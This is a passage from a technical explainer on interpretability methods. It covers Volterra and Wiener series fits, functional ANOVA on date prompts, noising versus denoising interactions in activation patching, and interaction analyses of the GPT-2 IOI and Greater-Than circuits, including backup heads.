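The formulas depend on the noise being white and Gaussian. A follow-up report by Schetzen derives a different set of terms for Gaussian noise whose successive values are correlated. Franz and Schölkopf point out that researchers have derived terms for several other types of input, but that each set works only for the type it was designed for.

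### How a linear fit absorbs a cubic term

The function y = x + x³ shows how much the inputs matter. Its linear Volterra coefficient is the slope at zero, which is always 1. The best linear fit to Gaussian inputs has a different coefficient. The average of x² is s² and the average of x⁴ is 3s⁴, so the coefficient is

(average of xy)/(average of x²) = (s² + 3s⁴)/s² = 1 + 3s².

In Wiener's form, the same function is

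y = (1 + 3s²)x + (x³ − 3s²x).

The linear part has variance (1 + 3s²)²s² and the cubic part has variance 6s⁶. This gives:

| Standard deviation s | Volterra coefficient | Best linear coefficient | Variance explained by the best linear fit | Variance explained using the Volterra coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 89% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 73% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 64% | 9% |

The function is the same in every row, but its best linear coefficient rises from 1.75 to 13. The linear fit explains at least 60% of the variance however large s becomes. For y = x³, which has no linear term, a linear fit explains exactly 60%. A linear fit that explains most of the variance is therefore weak evidence that a function is close to linear.

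With Gaussian inputs, the best linear coefficient for x + x³ is also the average of its slope, 1 + 3x². Methods that average derivatives over prompts, such as the Jacobian lens, also depend on the choice of prompts. Their averages can include higher-degree effects that would change on other text.

If x is always +1 or −1, the cubic term cannot be distinguished from the linear term, because x³ = x and the function equals 2x on every input. Experiments with two-valued inputs are common in vision research because they need fewer measurements. Miller, Vildavski and Norcia show that such inputs can make kernels harder to interpret, and propose a different way of coding the inputs to reduce the problem.

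### Truncation, estimation noise and unfamiliar inputs

A fitted series can be wrong for three reasons, and each needs a different check.

Truncation error comes from the terms left out. In the cubic example with s = 1, a linear fit leaves 27% of the variance unexplained however many samples it uses, and only a fit of higher degree can reduce that share. Miller, Vildavski and Norcia explain that researchers typically assume a maximum degree, fit the series and then check whether its predictions match the system's behaviour.

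With a limited number of samples, cross-correlation gives particularly noisy estimates because it averages products that vary a lot. In the same example, estimating the linear coefficient of 4 with a standard error of 1% takes about 76,000 samples. Estimating the cubic coefficient that precisely takes about 1.6 million, even if the linear term is already known exactly. Franz and Schölkopf report that cross-correlation typically needs several tens of thousands of samples. Ordinary regression would recover the example function exactly from four different inputs, because it fits all the coefficients of a cubic polynomial together and the outputs contain no measurement noise.

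Raising the degree reduces truncation error but usually increases estimation noise. Franz and Schölkopf saw this when they modelled how a computer monitor distorts brightness. With up to 1,000 training examples, cross-correlation of degree one or two gave test errors orders of magnitude higher than regression did. Adding third-degree terms increased the cross-correlation error further.

The remaining error comes from using the fit on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. At s = 0.5, the best linear fit is 1.75x. At x = 4 it predicts 7, but the function returns 68. That input is eight standard deviations from the mean, and one that extreme would turn up about once in 10¹⁵ samples, so testing on fresh inputs from the same distribution would not reveal the problem. The fit for s = 2 is too high at small inputs. At x = 0.1 it predicts 1.3, about 13 times the true value. Franz and Schölkopf warn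 that a system's response to an input that is rare in white noise may differ drastically from the model's prediction.

### Reducing the number of coefficients

Regression works with any type of input, but fitting every coefficient separately soon becomes impractical. Several methods reduce the work by assuming that the coefficients follow a pattern.

Franz and Schölkopf fit the function without listing its coefficients. For two input vectors x and z, the expression (1 + x·z)ᵖ implicitly compares all products of their entries up to degree p. The fitted function is a weighted sum of these comparisons between the input and each training example, so it needs one weight per example, whatever the degree. They tested this on a simulated system that applies a filter to an image of 16 by 16 pixels and raises the result to the fifth power. The degree-five terms for an image of this size have about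 9.5 billion distinct coefficients, but the filter was recognisable after 2,500 noisy examples.

This case was favourable because a single filter determined all those coefficients. Franz and Schölkopf acknowledge that the method cannot in general avoid the problem of too many inputs, and that it relies on the system having a smooth underlying structure. They also note that polynomials extrapolate poorly.

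Regularisation adds a penalty for coefficients that look implausible. Stoddard and Welsh (2018), in *Volterra Kernel Identification using Regularized Orthonormal Basis Functions*, describe each kernel with 15 standard curves instead of 70 separate delays, and penalise coefficients that do not vary smoothly and die away. Using the curves reduces the number of distinct degree-three coefficients from 59,640 to 680. In simulations, the method gave reasonably accurate models of degrees three and four, for which fitting each delay separately took too much computation. However, it slightly biases the estimates towards smooth, decaying kernels, and the right strength for the penalty is difficult to find.

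Low-rank methods replace a large table of coefficients with a few products of short lists. In *Coarse-Grained Nonlinear System Identification* (2020), Spanbauer and Hunter keep full detail for products of inputs that are close in time and use a low-rank summary for the rest. They predicted the brightness of a tungsten filament from its voltage, using one second of data and a memory of 128 samples:

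| Model | Coefficients of degree two | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 0 | 93.5% |
| all coefficients of degree two, with a penalty | 16,384 | 97.5% |
| low-rank summary for distant inputs | 1,920 | 99.4% |

With much more data, both nonlinear models reached 99.8%, so the low-rank model's advantage was that it needed fewer samples. The linear model also did well, although the filament's heating depends on the square of the voltage and its brightness on the fourth power of its temperature.

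The low-rank summary loses detail about products of distant inputs, which could be a serious problem in language. An induction head combines the current token with a pair of adjacent tokens that may be far back in the text, and it depends on their exact positions.

Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021), in *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*, try to recover some of the system's internal structure from previously estimated kernels. They assume that the system consists of parallel branches, each with a filter, a nonlinear function and another filter. This comes closer to a sum of paths, but the user has to choose the number of branches, and the search may not find the best solution.

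### What carries over to transformers

None of the studies above applied these estimation methods to a transformer. Tarafdar (2026), in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, builds Volterra kernels into new networks as trainable layers. Those kernels are parameters of the network, so people can read them directly, but this doesn't help with a transformer that lacks such layers.

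A low-degree fit to part of a transformer depends on the inputs, just as it does for a retina, and is subject to the same three kinds of error. Anyone who reports such a fit should therefore state which prompts it came from and test it on different ones. Transformers are in some ways easier to study than retinas, because they give essentially the same output each time they process the same text, and experimenters can choose the inputs and record every intermediate vector.

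Other parts of the theory fit less well. Text can't represent Gaussian noise, because tokens are discrete and no text lies halfway between "May" and "June". Experimenters can add noise to the embeddings instead, but the kernels then describe the model's behaviour on vectors that no text would produce. Another option is a yes-or-no variable for each possible token at each position, but GPT-2's vocabulary then gives about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens for every pair of positions.

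The softmax in each attention head is another obstacle. When a head splits its attention between two positions, the first gets weight 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its score minus the second's. The Taylor series of this function around d = 0 converges only when d is between −π and π. Once one position receives more than about 96% of the attention, adding more terms eventually makes the approximation worse. A polynomial fitted over a wider range can still be accurate, but its coefficients depend on that range.

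A transformer's memory does not have to fade either, since a head can attend to the first token as strongly as to the latest one. A head that picks the highest-scoring position anywhere in the text resembles the peak-hold device. A polynomial approximation may still be possible, because a text of fixed length gives the model a finite number of inputs. But a text of just 128 tokens enters GPT-2's first layer as 98,304 numbers. For a single output, a kernel of degree two would then have about 4.8 billion distinct coefficients, and a kernel of degree three about 160 trillion.

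### Interactions between a few chosen tokens

Researchers can make the problem manageable by varying only a few tokens. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (September 2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues did this with prompts about dates. In one prompt, a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, which is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model has to complete. The answer is July. If A, B and C are the three months given, the answer is C + (B − A), wrapping from December to January.

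Trying every combination of months takes 12³ = 1,728 prompts. For each one, Arora and colleagues recorded φ, the residual stream at the last token, after every layer. They then split it using a method called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance):

φ(A,B,C) = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC.

Here μ is the average over all prompts. The term h_A is the average over all prompts with a given first month, minus μ. The term h_AB is the average over all prompts with given first and second months, minus μ, h_A and h_B. The three-way term h_ABC is the remainder. The sum is exact, and its terms are uncorrelated over the prompts, like Wiener's. The method works with discrete tokens because it only averages over prompts that the experimenters ran. "Two-way" and "three-way" refer here to the number of tokens, not components of the model.

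These terms also depend on how often each input occurs. For XOR, the interaction term accounts for all of the variance if each input is 1 half the time, but only 22% if each is 1 a tenth of the time, with the separate terms accounting for the other 78%. Interactions that require several rare inputs can therefore look negligible when averaged over ordinary data.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the model uses each term by subtracting it from the stream at one layer and letting the model continue. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Without intervention, the right month was among the model's three most likely answers on 85.4% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing. The results depended on the layer:

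- Removing the two-way term for A and B lowered accuracy most around layers 15 to 17.
- Removing the three-way term lowered accuracy sharply after layer 17.
- Removing the two-way term for B and C, or the one for C and A, had little effect at any layer.

The last two terms also clearly followed the differences between their months, but the model barely used this structure. A clear pattern in an interaction term is therefore not evidence that the term matters. Control experiments suggest that such patterns can arise just because the tokens occur together.

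The two important terms are steps in one computation. Removing the two-way term at layer 15 prevented the three-way term from appearing later. Changing the two-way term in the middle layers or the three-way term in later ones also let Arora and colleagues shift the predicted month by a chosen amount. When they removed the two-way term for months, the corresponding term from prompts about hours restored much of the lost accuracy. They found a similar progression in six other models.

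Keeping only the average and the three-way term after layer 17 gave higher accuracy than the intact model. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms may interfere with the computation in the last few layers. The truncated stream corrects some of the model's mistakes, which makes it less faithful to the model but raises its score on a test that counts only right answers.

The method measures interactions only among the tokens that vary. If a month interacts with a word that is the same in every prompt, the effect appears to come from the month alone. Arora and colleagues varied names, dates and synonyms for "conference" across ten versions of the prompt but kept the wording around them fixed. Varying more of the wording quickly becomes impractical, because the number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of varied tokens. With ten months instead of three, the full set would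 contain about 62 billion prompts.

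## Measuring how one component's effect depends on the rest

Arora and colleagues measured interactions between tokens by running every combination of a few of them. We can measure interactions between a model's components with far fewer runs, four forward passes on a pair of prompts, if we ask only how much one component's effect depends on the state of everything else.

### The four runs

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the contrasting prompt and M the component under test, such as an attention head. Y is a number that summarises the output, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The four runs are:

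1. Y(a): the clean prompt, with nothing changed.
2. Y(a′): the contrasting prompt, with nothing changed.
3. Y(a, M(a′)): the clean prompt, with M set to its value on the contrasting prompt.
4. Y(a′, M(a)): the contrasting prompt, with M set to its value on the clean prompt.

In this notation, noising M lowers the score by Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), and denoising it raises the score by Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). Both experiments switch M between the same two values, but the rest of the model processes a different prompt in each. If M acted independently of the rest, the two effects would be equal. The interaction term is the gap between them, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues write as

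INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

The full difference between the prompts, Y(a) − Y(a′), is then the sum of the effect of switching M alone, the effect of switching everything else alone, and the interaction. For f₁ in the two-module case, with x = 1 as the clean prompt and x = 0 as the contrast, these are 0.55, 1.20 and 0.20. A sum of only the first two leaves the interaction in the remainder.

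All components share the two unchanged runs, so testing GPT-2's 144 heads takes 290 runs per pair of prompts, about twice as many as noising alone.

The names of these effects can mislead because researchers use them differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in causal inference, used it for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. Checking which runs a paper compares is safer than relying on the name.

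### Why every component has a bypass

An interaction requires a route around the component, which the skip connections provide for every component, and a nonlinear step after it. When a head writes h into the stream, the later layers receive r + h, where r is the incoming stream plus the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The same is true when an MLP writes h, except that r is the stream the MLP reads.

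Let r′ and h′ be the same quantities on the contrasting prompt, and let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the output score. The four runs give Ψ(r + h), Ψ(r′ + h′), Ψ(r + h′) and Ψ(r′ + h). Noising replaces h with h′ while keeping r, and denoising replaces h′ with h while keeping r′. If Ψ is linear, r and r′ cancel and the two effects are equal. Otherwise, each effect can depend on what came through the bypass.

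Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose the clean prompt switches two components A and B from 0 to 1, and a third component combines them. Applying the definition of INT to A gives:

| Output | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
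| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Noising misses A in the second row because B is enough without it, and denoising misses A in the first row because B is still off. The components a study can find therefore depend on which experiment it uses.

### The curvature bound

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

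|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · K.

Here δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δB is the change in the bypass, and K is the largest curvature of Ψ between the four runs. Curvature is the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. The four values of the stream form the corners of a parallelogram, and K is the maximum over all of it. The proof goes as follows:

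1. Define g(s,t) = Ψ(z′ + s·δM + t·δB), where z′ is the stream on the contrasting prompt. Moving s from 0 to 1 switches the component, and moving t from 0 to 1 switches the bypass.
2. The noising effect is g(1,1) − g(0,1), and the denoising effect is g(1,0) − g(0,0).
3. Each effect is the integral of the slope in s. Their difference is therefore the integral of how much that slope changes as t goes from 0 to 1, which is a double integral of the second derivative ∂²g/∂s∂t.
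4. At every point, this derivative is at most ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · K, and so is its average over the square.

In the two-module case, Ψ(z) = z + 0.2z², which has a curvature of 0.4 everywhere. Between x = 1 and the contrasting input x = 0, the component changes by 0.5 and the bypass by 1. The product of these changes and the curvature, 0.5 × 1 × 0.4, is exactly the interaction of 0.20. If the contrasting input is x = 0.5 instead, both changes are half as large and the interaction falls to 0.05. Moving the prompts closer together reduces the interaction faster than it reduces the component's own change.

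The bound requires Ψ to be smooth. The softmax, the usual normalisation steps and activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are smooth, but ReLU is not. If the stream is −1 on the contrasting prompt, and the component and the bypass each add 1, a ReLU returns 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the four runs. The interaction is therefore 1, even though the ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink at 0.

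The interaction is exactly zero, with or without smoothness, in two cases:

- The component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts.
- The downstream map is additively separable between the four runs, which means that moving the component and the bypass together has the sum of their separate effects. This includes affine maps, which are linear apart from a constant.

A path-sum explanation gives each component a fixed contribution. This is reasonable when the prompts are close, or when the later layers are nearly affine or separable over the range in question. Otherwise, a contribution measured in one context may not predict the effect of the same change in another.

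A measured interaction of zero is only limited evidence of independence, because positive and negative curvature can cancel within the parallelogram and the test covers only two states of the bypass. Choosing similar prompts also narrows the claim because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching traces only what differs between them. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" can find components that process the landmark, but not those that detect that the text is English or that a location should come next. They recommend using narrow contrasts to explore a model and, to confirm a circuit, contrasts that vary everything in the proposed mechanism.

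### The indirect object identification task

The best test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task performed by the GPT-2 circuit that did badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

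Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| previous token | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| duplicate token | 3 | find the first "John" from the second one and record where it was |
| induction | 4 | do the same job using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
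| name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| negative name mover | 2 | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| backup name mover | 8 | compensate when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Because of the backups, removing all three name movers does little damage. In a later replication, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing them changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57.

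The circuit is useful for studying interactions because Wang and colleagues removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones. The roles in the table therefore provide an independent check on what the interaction values mean.

### Heads that change rank

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each contrasting prompt kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. Wang and colleagues had replaced head outputs with averages over such prompts. Measuring the interaction requires two runs on a contrasting prompt, and an average cannot be used for these because it does not come from any single input.

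The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for seven of the heads. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
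| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest effect of any head, 2.575, when it alone receives the clean value. Noising, the usual experiment, shows only about a ninth of that effect because the interaction cancels most of it, so 2.575 greatly overestimates the damage from noising the head. Noising looks even more misleading for L9H6. This head copies the right name, but giving it the contrasting value in the clean run improves the model's score.

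The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank among the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the contrasting prompt has no repeated name for this mechanism to work on. Restoring one of these heads can redirect the name movers, but "Mary" and "John" are not in the prompt for them to copy, so the logit difference between those two names barely changes.

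Reporting both effects is more informative than averaging them. One measures what the head can do when the rest of the model runs on the contrasting prompt, and the other measures what the clean run loses without the head. For L9H9 the average is 1.43, which is the head's Shapley value if we treat the head and its bypass as the two players. As with the path scores discussed earlier, neither experiment produces that number.

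The sign of the interaction partly indicates a head's role. It is negative for all three name movers and for the four backup heads that most resemble them, but not for all the backup heads. It is positive for the S-inhibition heads and all the heads that detect repetition. But it is also positive for the negative name movers, which do a very different job, so a positive sign does not identify an "and" gate. We also can't tell from the number which other heads are responsible, because that requires changing several components together.

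These figures are averages, and the effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the size of its average. With 1,000 prompts the averages are fairly precise, but they can be poor predictions of the effect on a single prompt.

### Agreement across tasks and models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two measures across all of a model's heads. They ranked the heads by each measure and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they have no consistent relation.

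| Task and contrast | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

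In the Greater-Than task, the model reads that an event lasted from, say, 1732 to "17" and has to continue with a number above 32. In the contrasting prompt, the first year ends in 01 instead.

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the clearest evidence that the choice of contrast matters, because the task and the model are the same. Comparisons between tasks are less clear, since the tasks need different mechanisms. The low rank correlations for larger models could be partly due to many heads with effects close to zero, because a rank correlation gives the order of unimportant heads as much weight as the order of important ones. In GPT-2 small, however, the table of individual heads shows that the disagreement extends to the top of the ranking.

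Scores agree better under the name-swapping contrast partly because it tests less of the circuit. Noising with this contrast would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the contrast uses three unrelated names. An experimenter who chose the contrast with the smallest interactions would get more consistent scores but miss part of the circuit.

### Why compiled models can mislead

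Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on models whose mechanism they already know. Tracr produces such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in the 129 Tracr programs from InterpBench, a collection of models for such tests. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

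This is because Tracr gives every variable in the program its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the inputs, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects add up, even if individual operations are strongly nonlinear.

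A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on most of these programs and fail on a trained model. A good score on compiled models shows that the method works when effects are separable. The rankings for GPT-2 suggest that effects in trained models often aren't separable.

### Patching and ablation can disagree without an interaction

A gap between noising and denoising always indicates an interaction, but a gap between patching and ablation may not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares patching with deleting part of a component's weights. In a purely additive model, patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on two prompts, while deleting the component changes the score by the size of its contribution on one prompt.

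Suppose two components each contribute +1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the rest of the model always contributes 0.5. The contributions sum to a score of 2.5 on A and −1.5 on B, and the sign of the score determines the answer. Patching either component's value from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and reverses its answer. Deleting either component leaves scores of 1.5 and −0.5, so neither answer changes. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under deletion, even though the contributions simply add.

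Khemais also tested how well an additive model predicts the effects of deletions in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Predictions of the edited network's behaviour tended to be worse when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between interaction size and prediction quality across 39 sets of deleted components. A clear gap separated the good cases from the bad ones in the first 14 sets, but not in the other 25. The result supports measuring the interaction, but it does not provide a threshold below which an explanation is safe.

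### Interactions between layers

The curvature bound gives a usable number only if we know K for all the later layers together. Khemais worked out parts of this calculation. For a head and the MLP in its own layer, the additive prediction is exact if only the MLP loses some of its weights, because the MLP still receives the same input. If the head loses some of its weights, the MLP's input changes and an interaction can appear.

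Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, extends the analysis to two layers. Let t₁ and t₂ run from 0 to 1 and set how much of the chosen deletion takes place in the earlier and the later layer. If H(t₁,t₂) is the resulting score, the interaction between the layers is

R = H(1,1) − H(1,0) − H(0,1) + H(0,0) = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁dt₂.

This has the same form as INT, except that the deletion in the other layer replaces the change in the bypass. The identity is exact however far apart the layers are, but it does not require R to be small.

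In the small transformers, R was often not small. Khemais took 18 sets of components that spanned several layers and measured each on 80 pairs of inputs. The interactions had a median size of 0.31 logits within layers and 0.59 logits between layers. The total had a median size of only 0.30 logits because the two parts often partly cancelled. One could therefore infer little about the total from a bound on the interactions within layers.

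To bound R, one has to know how strongly a change in the earlier layer can affect the input of the later one. Attention is the difficult part. Khemais calculates how a head's output o responds when the normalised vector uⱼ at an earlier position changes:

∂o/∂uⱼ = pⱼV + pⱼ(vⱼ − o)(Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d.

In this formula, pⱼ is the attention weight on that position, vⱼ is the value there, q is the current query, and d is the size of the head. V and K are the matrices that produce values and keys. A frozen path sum includes the first term, which is the change in the copied content with attention held fixed, but omits the second, which is the effect of the change in attention.

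Khemais presents this formula as new, but *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier work with the first closed form for a head's full derivative. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) had already given explicit formulas of this kind for a modified type of attention. The full derivative also covers changes at the current position, which alter the query as well.

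Yudin and colleagues show how the attention pattern limits the second kind of effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest attention weights, the softmax amplifies a small change in the scores by at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). With two positions, this limit is 0.5 when they share attention equally and about 0.02 when one gets 99%. For small changes, freezing is therefore safest when a head attends almost entirely to one token, though a larger change can still move its attention elsewhere.

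Khemais turned the derivative into an upper bound and checked it on six heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, using two earlier positions for each head and 24 random changes at each position. The bound held in all 12 cases. The version that uses the recorded attention weights, values and queries was 12 to 111 times the largest measured response, with a median of 71. A version that replaces the recorded values and queries with limits calculated from the weights was typically about 170,000 times too high.

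The test was easy to pass because 24 random directions in a space of 1,536 dimensions are unlikely to come near the one with the strongest response. For the same reason, the bound may be tighter than these factors suggest.

Even so, the bound does not yet extend across many layers. The obvious method multiplies the limits for all the layers in between, which also multiplies their errors. If the limits for three layers were each 71 times too high, their product would be about 360,000 times too high. Multiplying also assumes that every layer passes on the kind of change that the next layer amplifies most. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) describes the same difficulty in ordinary feed-forward networks, where theoretical limits are much larger than the true ones. Khemais did not test the multiplied bound but expects it to be loose.

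Measurements on ordinary text can miss the worst case. Castin and colleagues prove that if the input vectors are limited in size, attention's sensitivity to small changes in them grows at most as the square root of the text's length. In the language models GPT-2 and BERT, it grew only as the fourth root on real text, but they also constructed inputs to the attention layers for which it grew as the square root.

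For particular prompts, direct measurement is more informative than these bounds. Khemais searched Qwen for the components that mattered most on five IOI examples, and in three of the examples these included both a head and an MLP. Zeroing one head and one MLP together had an effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects' combined size. The head and the MLP were in different layers in all three cases, so the single-layer theory did not apply.

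## Finding components that matter only together

When Khemais zeroed one head and one MLP together, only one interaction was possible. With larger sets, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects can come from pairs, triples or the whole set acting together. To predict the effect of a joint ablation, we need to know which interactions are large, but there are far too many to measure one by one.

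### Splitting a joint effect

Let D(S) be the cost of ablating a set S of components, meaning the intact model's score minus its score without S. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this cost is always the sum of one term for each nonempty subset T of S:

D(S) = Σ I(T), where I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R).

The second sum runs over all subsets R of T, and |T| is the number of components in T. For a single component, I is just its cost. For pairs and triples:

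- I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)
- I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

To prove the formula, we substitute the second sum into the first and count how often each D(R) appears. If R lacks k of the components in S, D(R) appears once for each way of adding any number of those k to R, including none, and its sign alternates with the number added. These signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵏ, which is zero unless k = 0, so only D(S) remains.

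Yan and colleagues used the same kind of formula but started from a model with every block switched off, which gives different terms. For eight interchangeable blocks, all 255 terms are nonzero in their version. When the formula starts from the intact model, only the term for all eight blocks is nonzero, because removing seven or fewer has no effect.

A positive pair term means that ablating A and B together reduces performance more than the two separate ablations combined, for example because A and B can replace each other. If the model needs both, ablating either one reduces performance as much as ablating both, so the term is negative. The single-component interaction INT has the opposite signs, so it is positive when the model needs both.

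The number of terms is 2ⁿ − 1 for n components:

| Components | Pairs | Triples | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 325 | 2,600 | 67,108,863 |
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 487,344 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B | 523,776 | 178,433,024 | about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

### The early MLPs of the Greater-Than circuit

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes a date range with a two-digit ending. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the task by subtracting the average logit of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones. They ablated an MLP by replacing its output with its average output over prompts in which the first year ends in 01.

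Removing MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, and removing both reduced it by 1.107. The separate reductions add up to only 0.891, so the interaction is 0.216, about a fifth of the joint reduction. Once MLP 2 is gone, removing MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.590 instead of 0.374.

The researchers who discovered this circuit had described its early MLPs as a chain in which each MLP relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. In a pure chain, removing an early MLP takes away part of the later ones' input, so every interaction should be zero or negative. Two of the six are positive:

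| Pair | Interaction |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 |

MLP 2 therefore seems to do some of what MLPs 1 and 3 do. All six signs stayed the same when the team used values from individual contrasting prompts instead of averages. MLPs 1 and 3 may still interact despite the small value for that pair, because two MLPs can both depend on and partly replace each other, and the two effects would then cancel.

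### Why removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

On the IOI task, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The larger ablation lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. These heads therefore shift the model towards the correct name when the circuit is working and towards the wrong name when it is missing. The interaction between the two groups is the heads' effect without the circuit minus their effect with it, −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52.

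The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it measures the 1.44 but cannot detect the reversal. The reversal also distorts scores that divide a circuit's effect by the effect of ablating every head, and here such a score would be 129%.

Pairs of heads inside the circuit have similar but smaller interactions. The S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition. All 36 interactions between the two kinds of head are negative, as they would be in a chain, and the strongest is −0.503.

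The two negative name movers lower the right name's logit. The S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with them, although neither kind of head is a backup for the other. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, each negative name mover does only about half as much harm, so removing that name mover brings a smaller benefit. A positive interaction can therefore mean either that one component replaces another or that a harmful component has become less harmful.

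### Self-repair and the backup heads

To see how the IOI backups compensate for missing name movers, Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads writes directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one, before and after zeroing the name movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
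| logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads do not add up to the logit difference because MLPs and embeddings also contribute.)

In a sum of direct paths, the name movers contribute 2.52, but removing them causes a drop of only 0.28. Predicting the effect of removal from the path scores would therefore overestimate it ninefold.

The backups provide only about half of the compensation. They write 1.11 more than before, and the other heads' total rises by 1.17. Part of the 1.17 probably comes from the negative name movers. These heads suppress names that other heads are already copying, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

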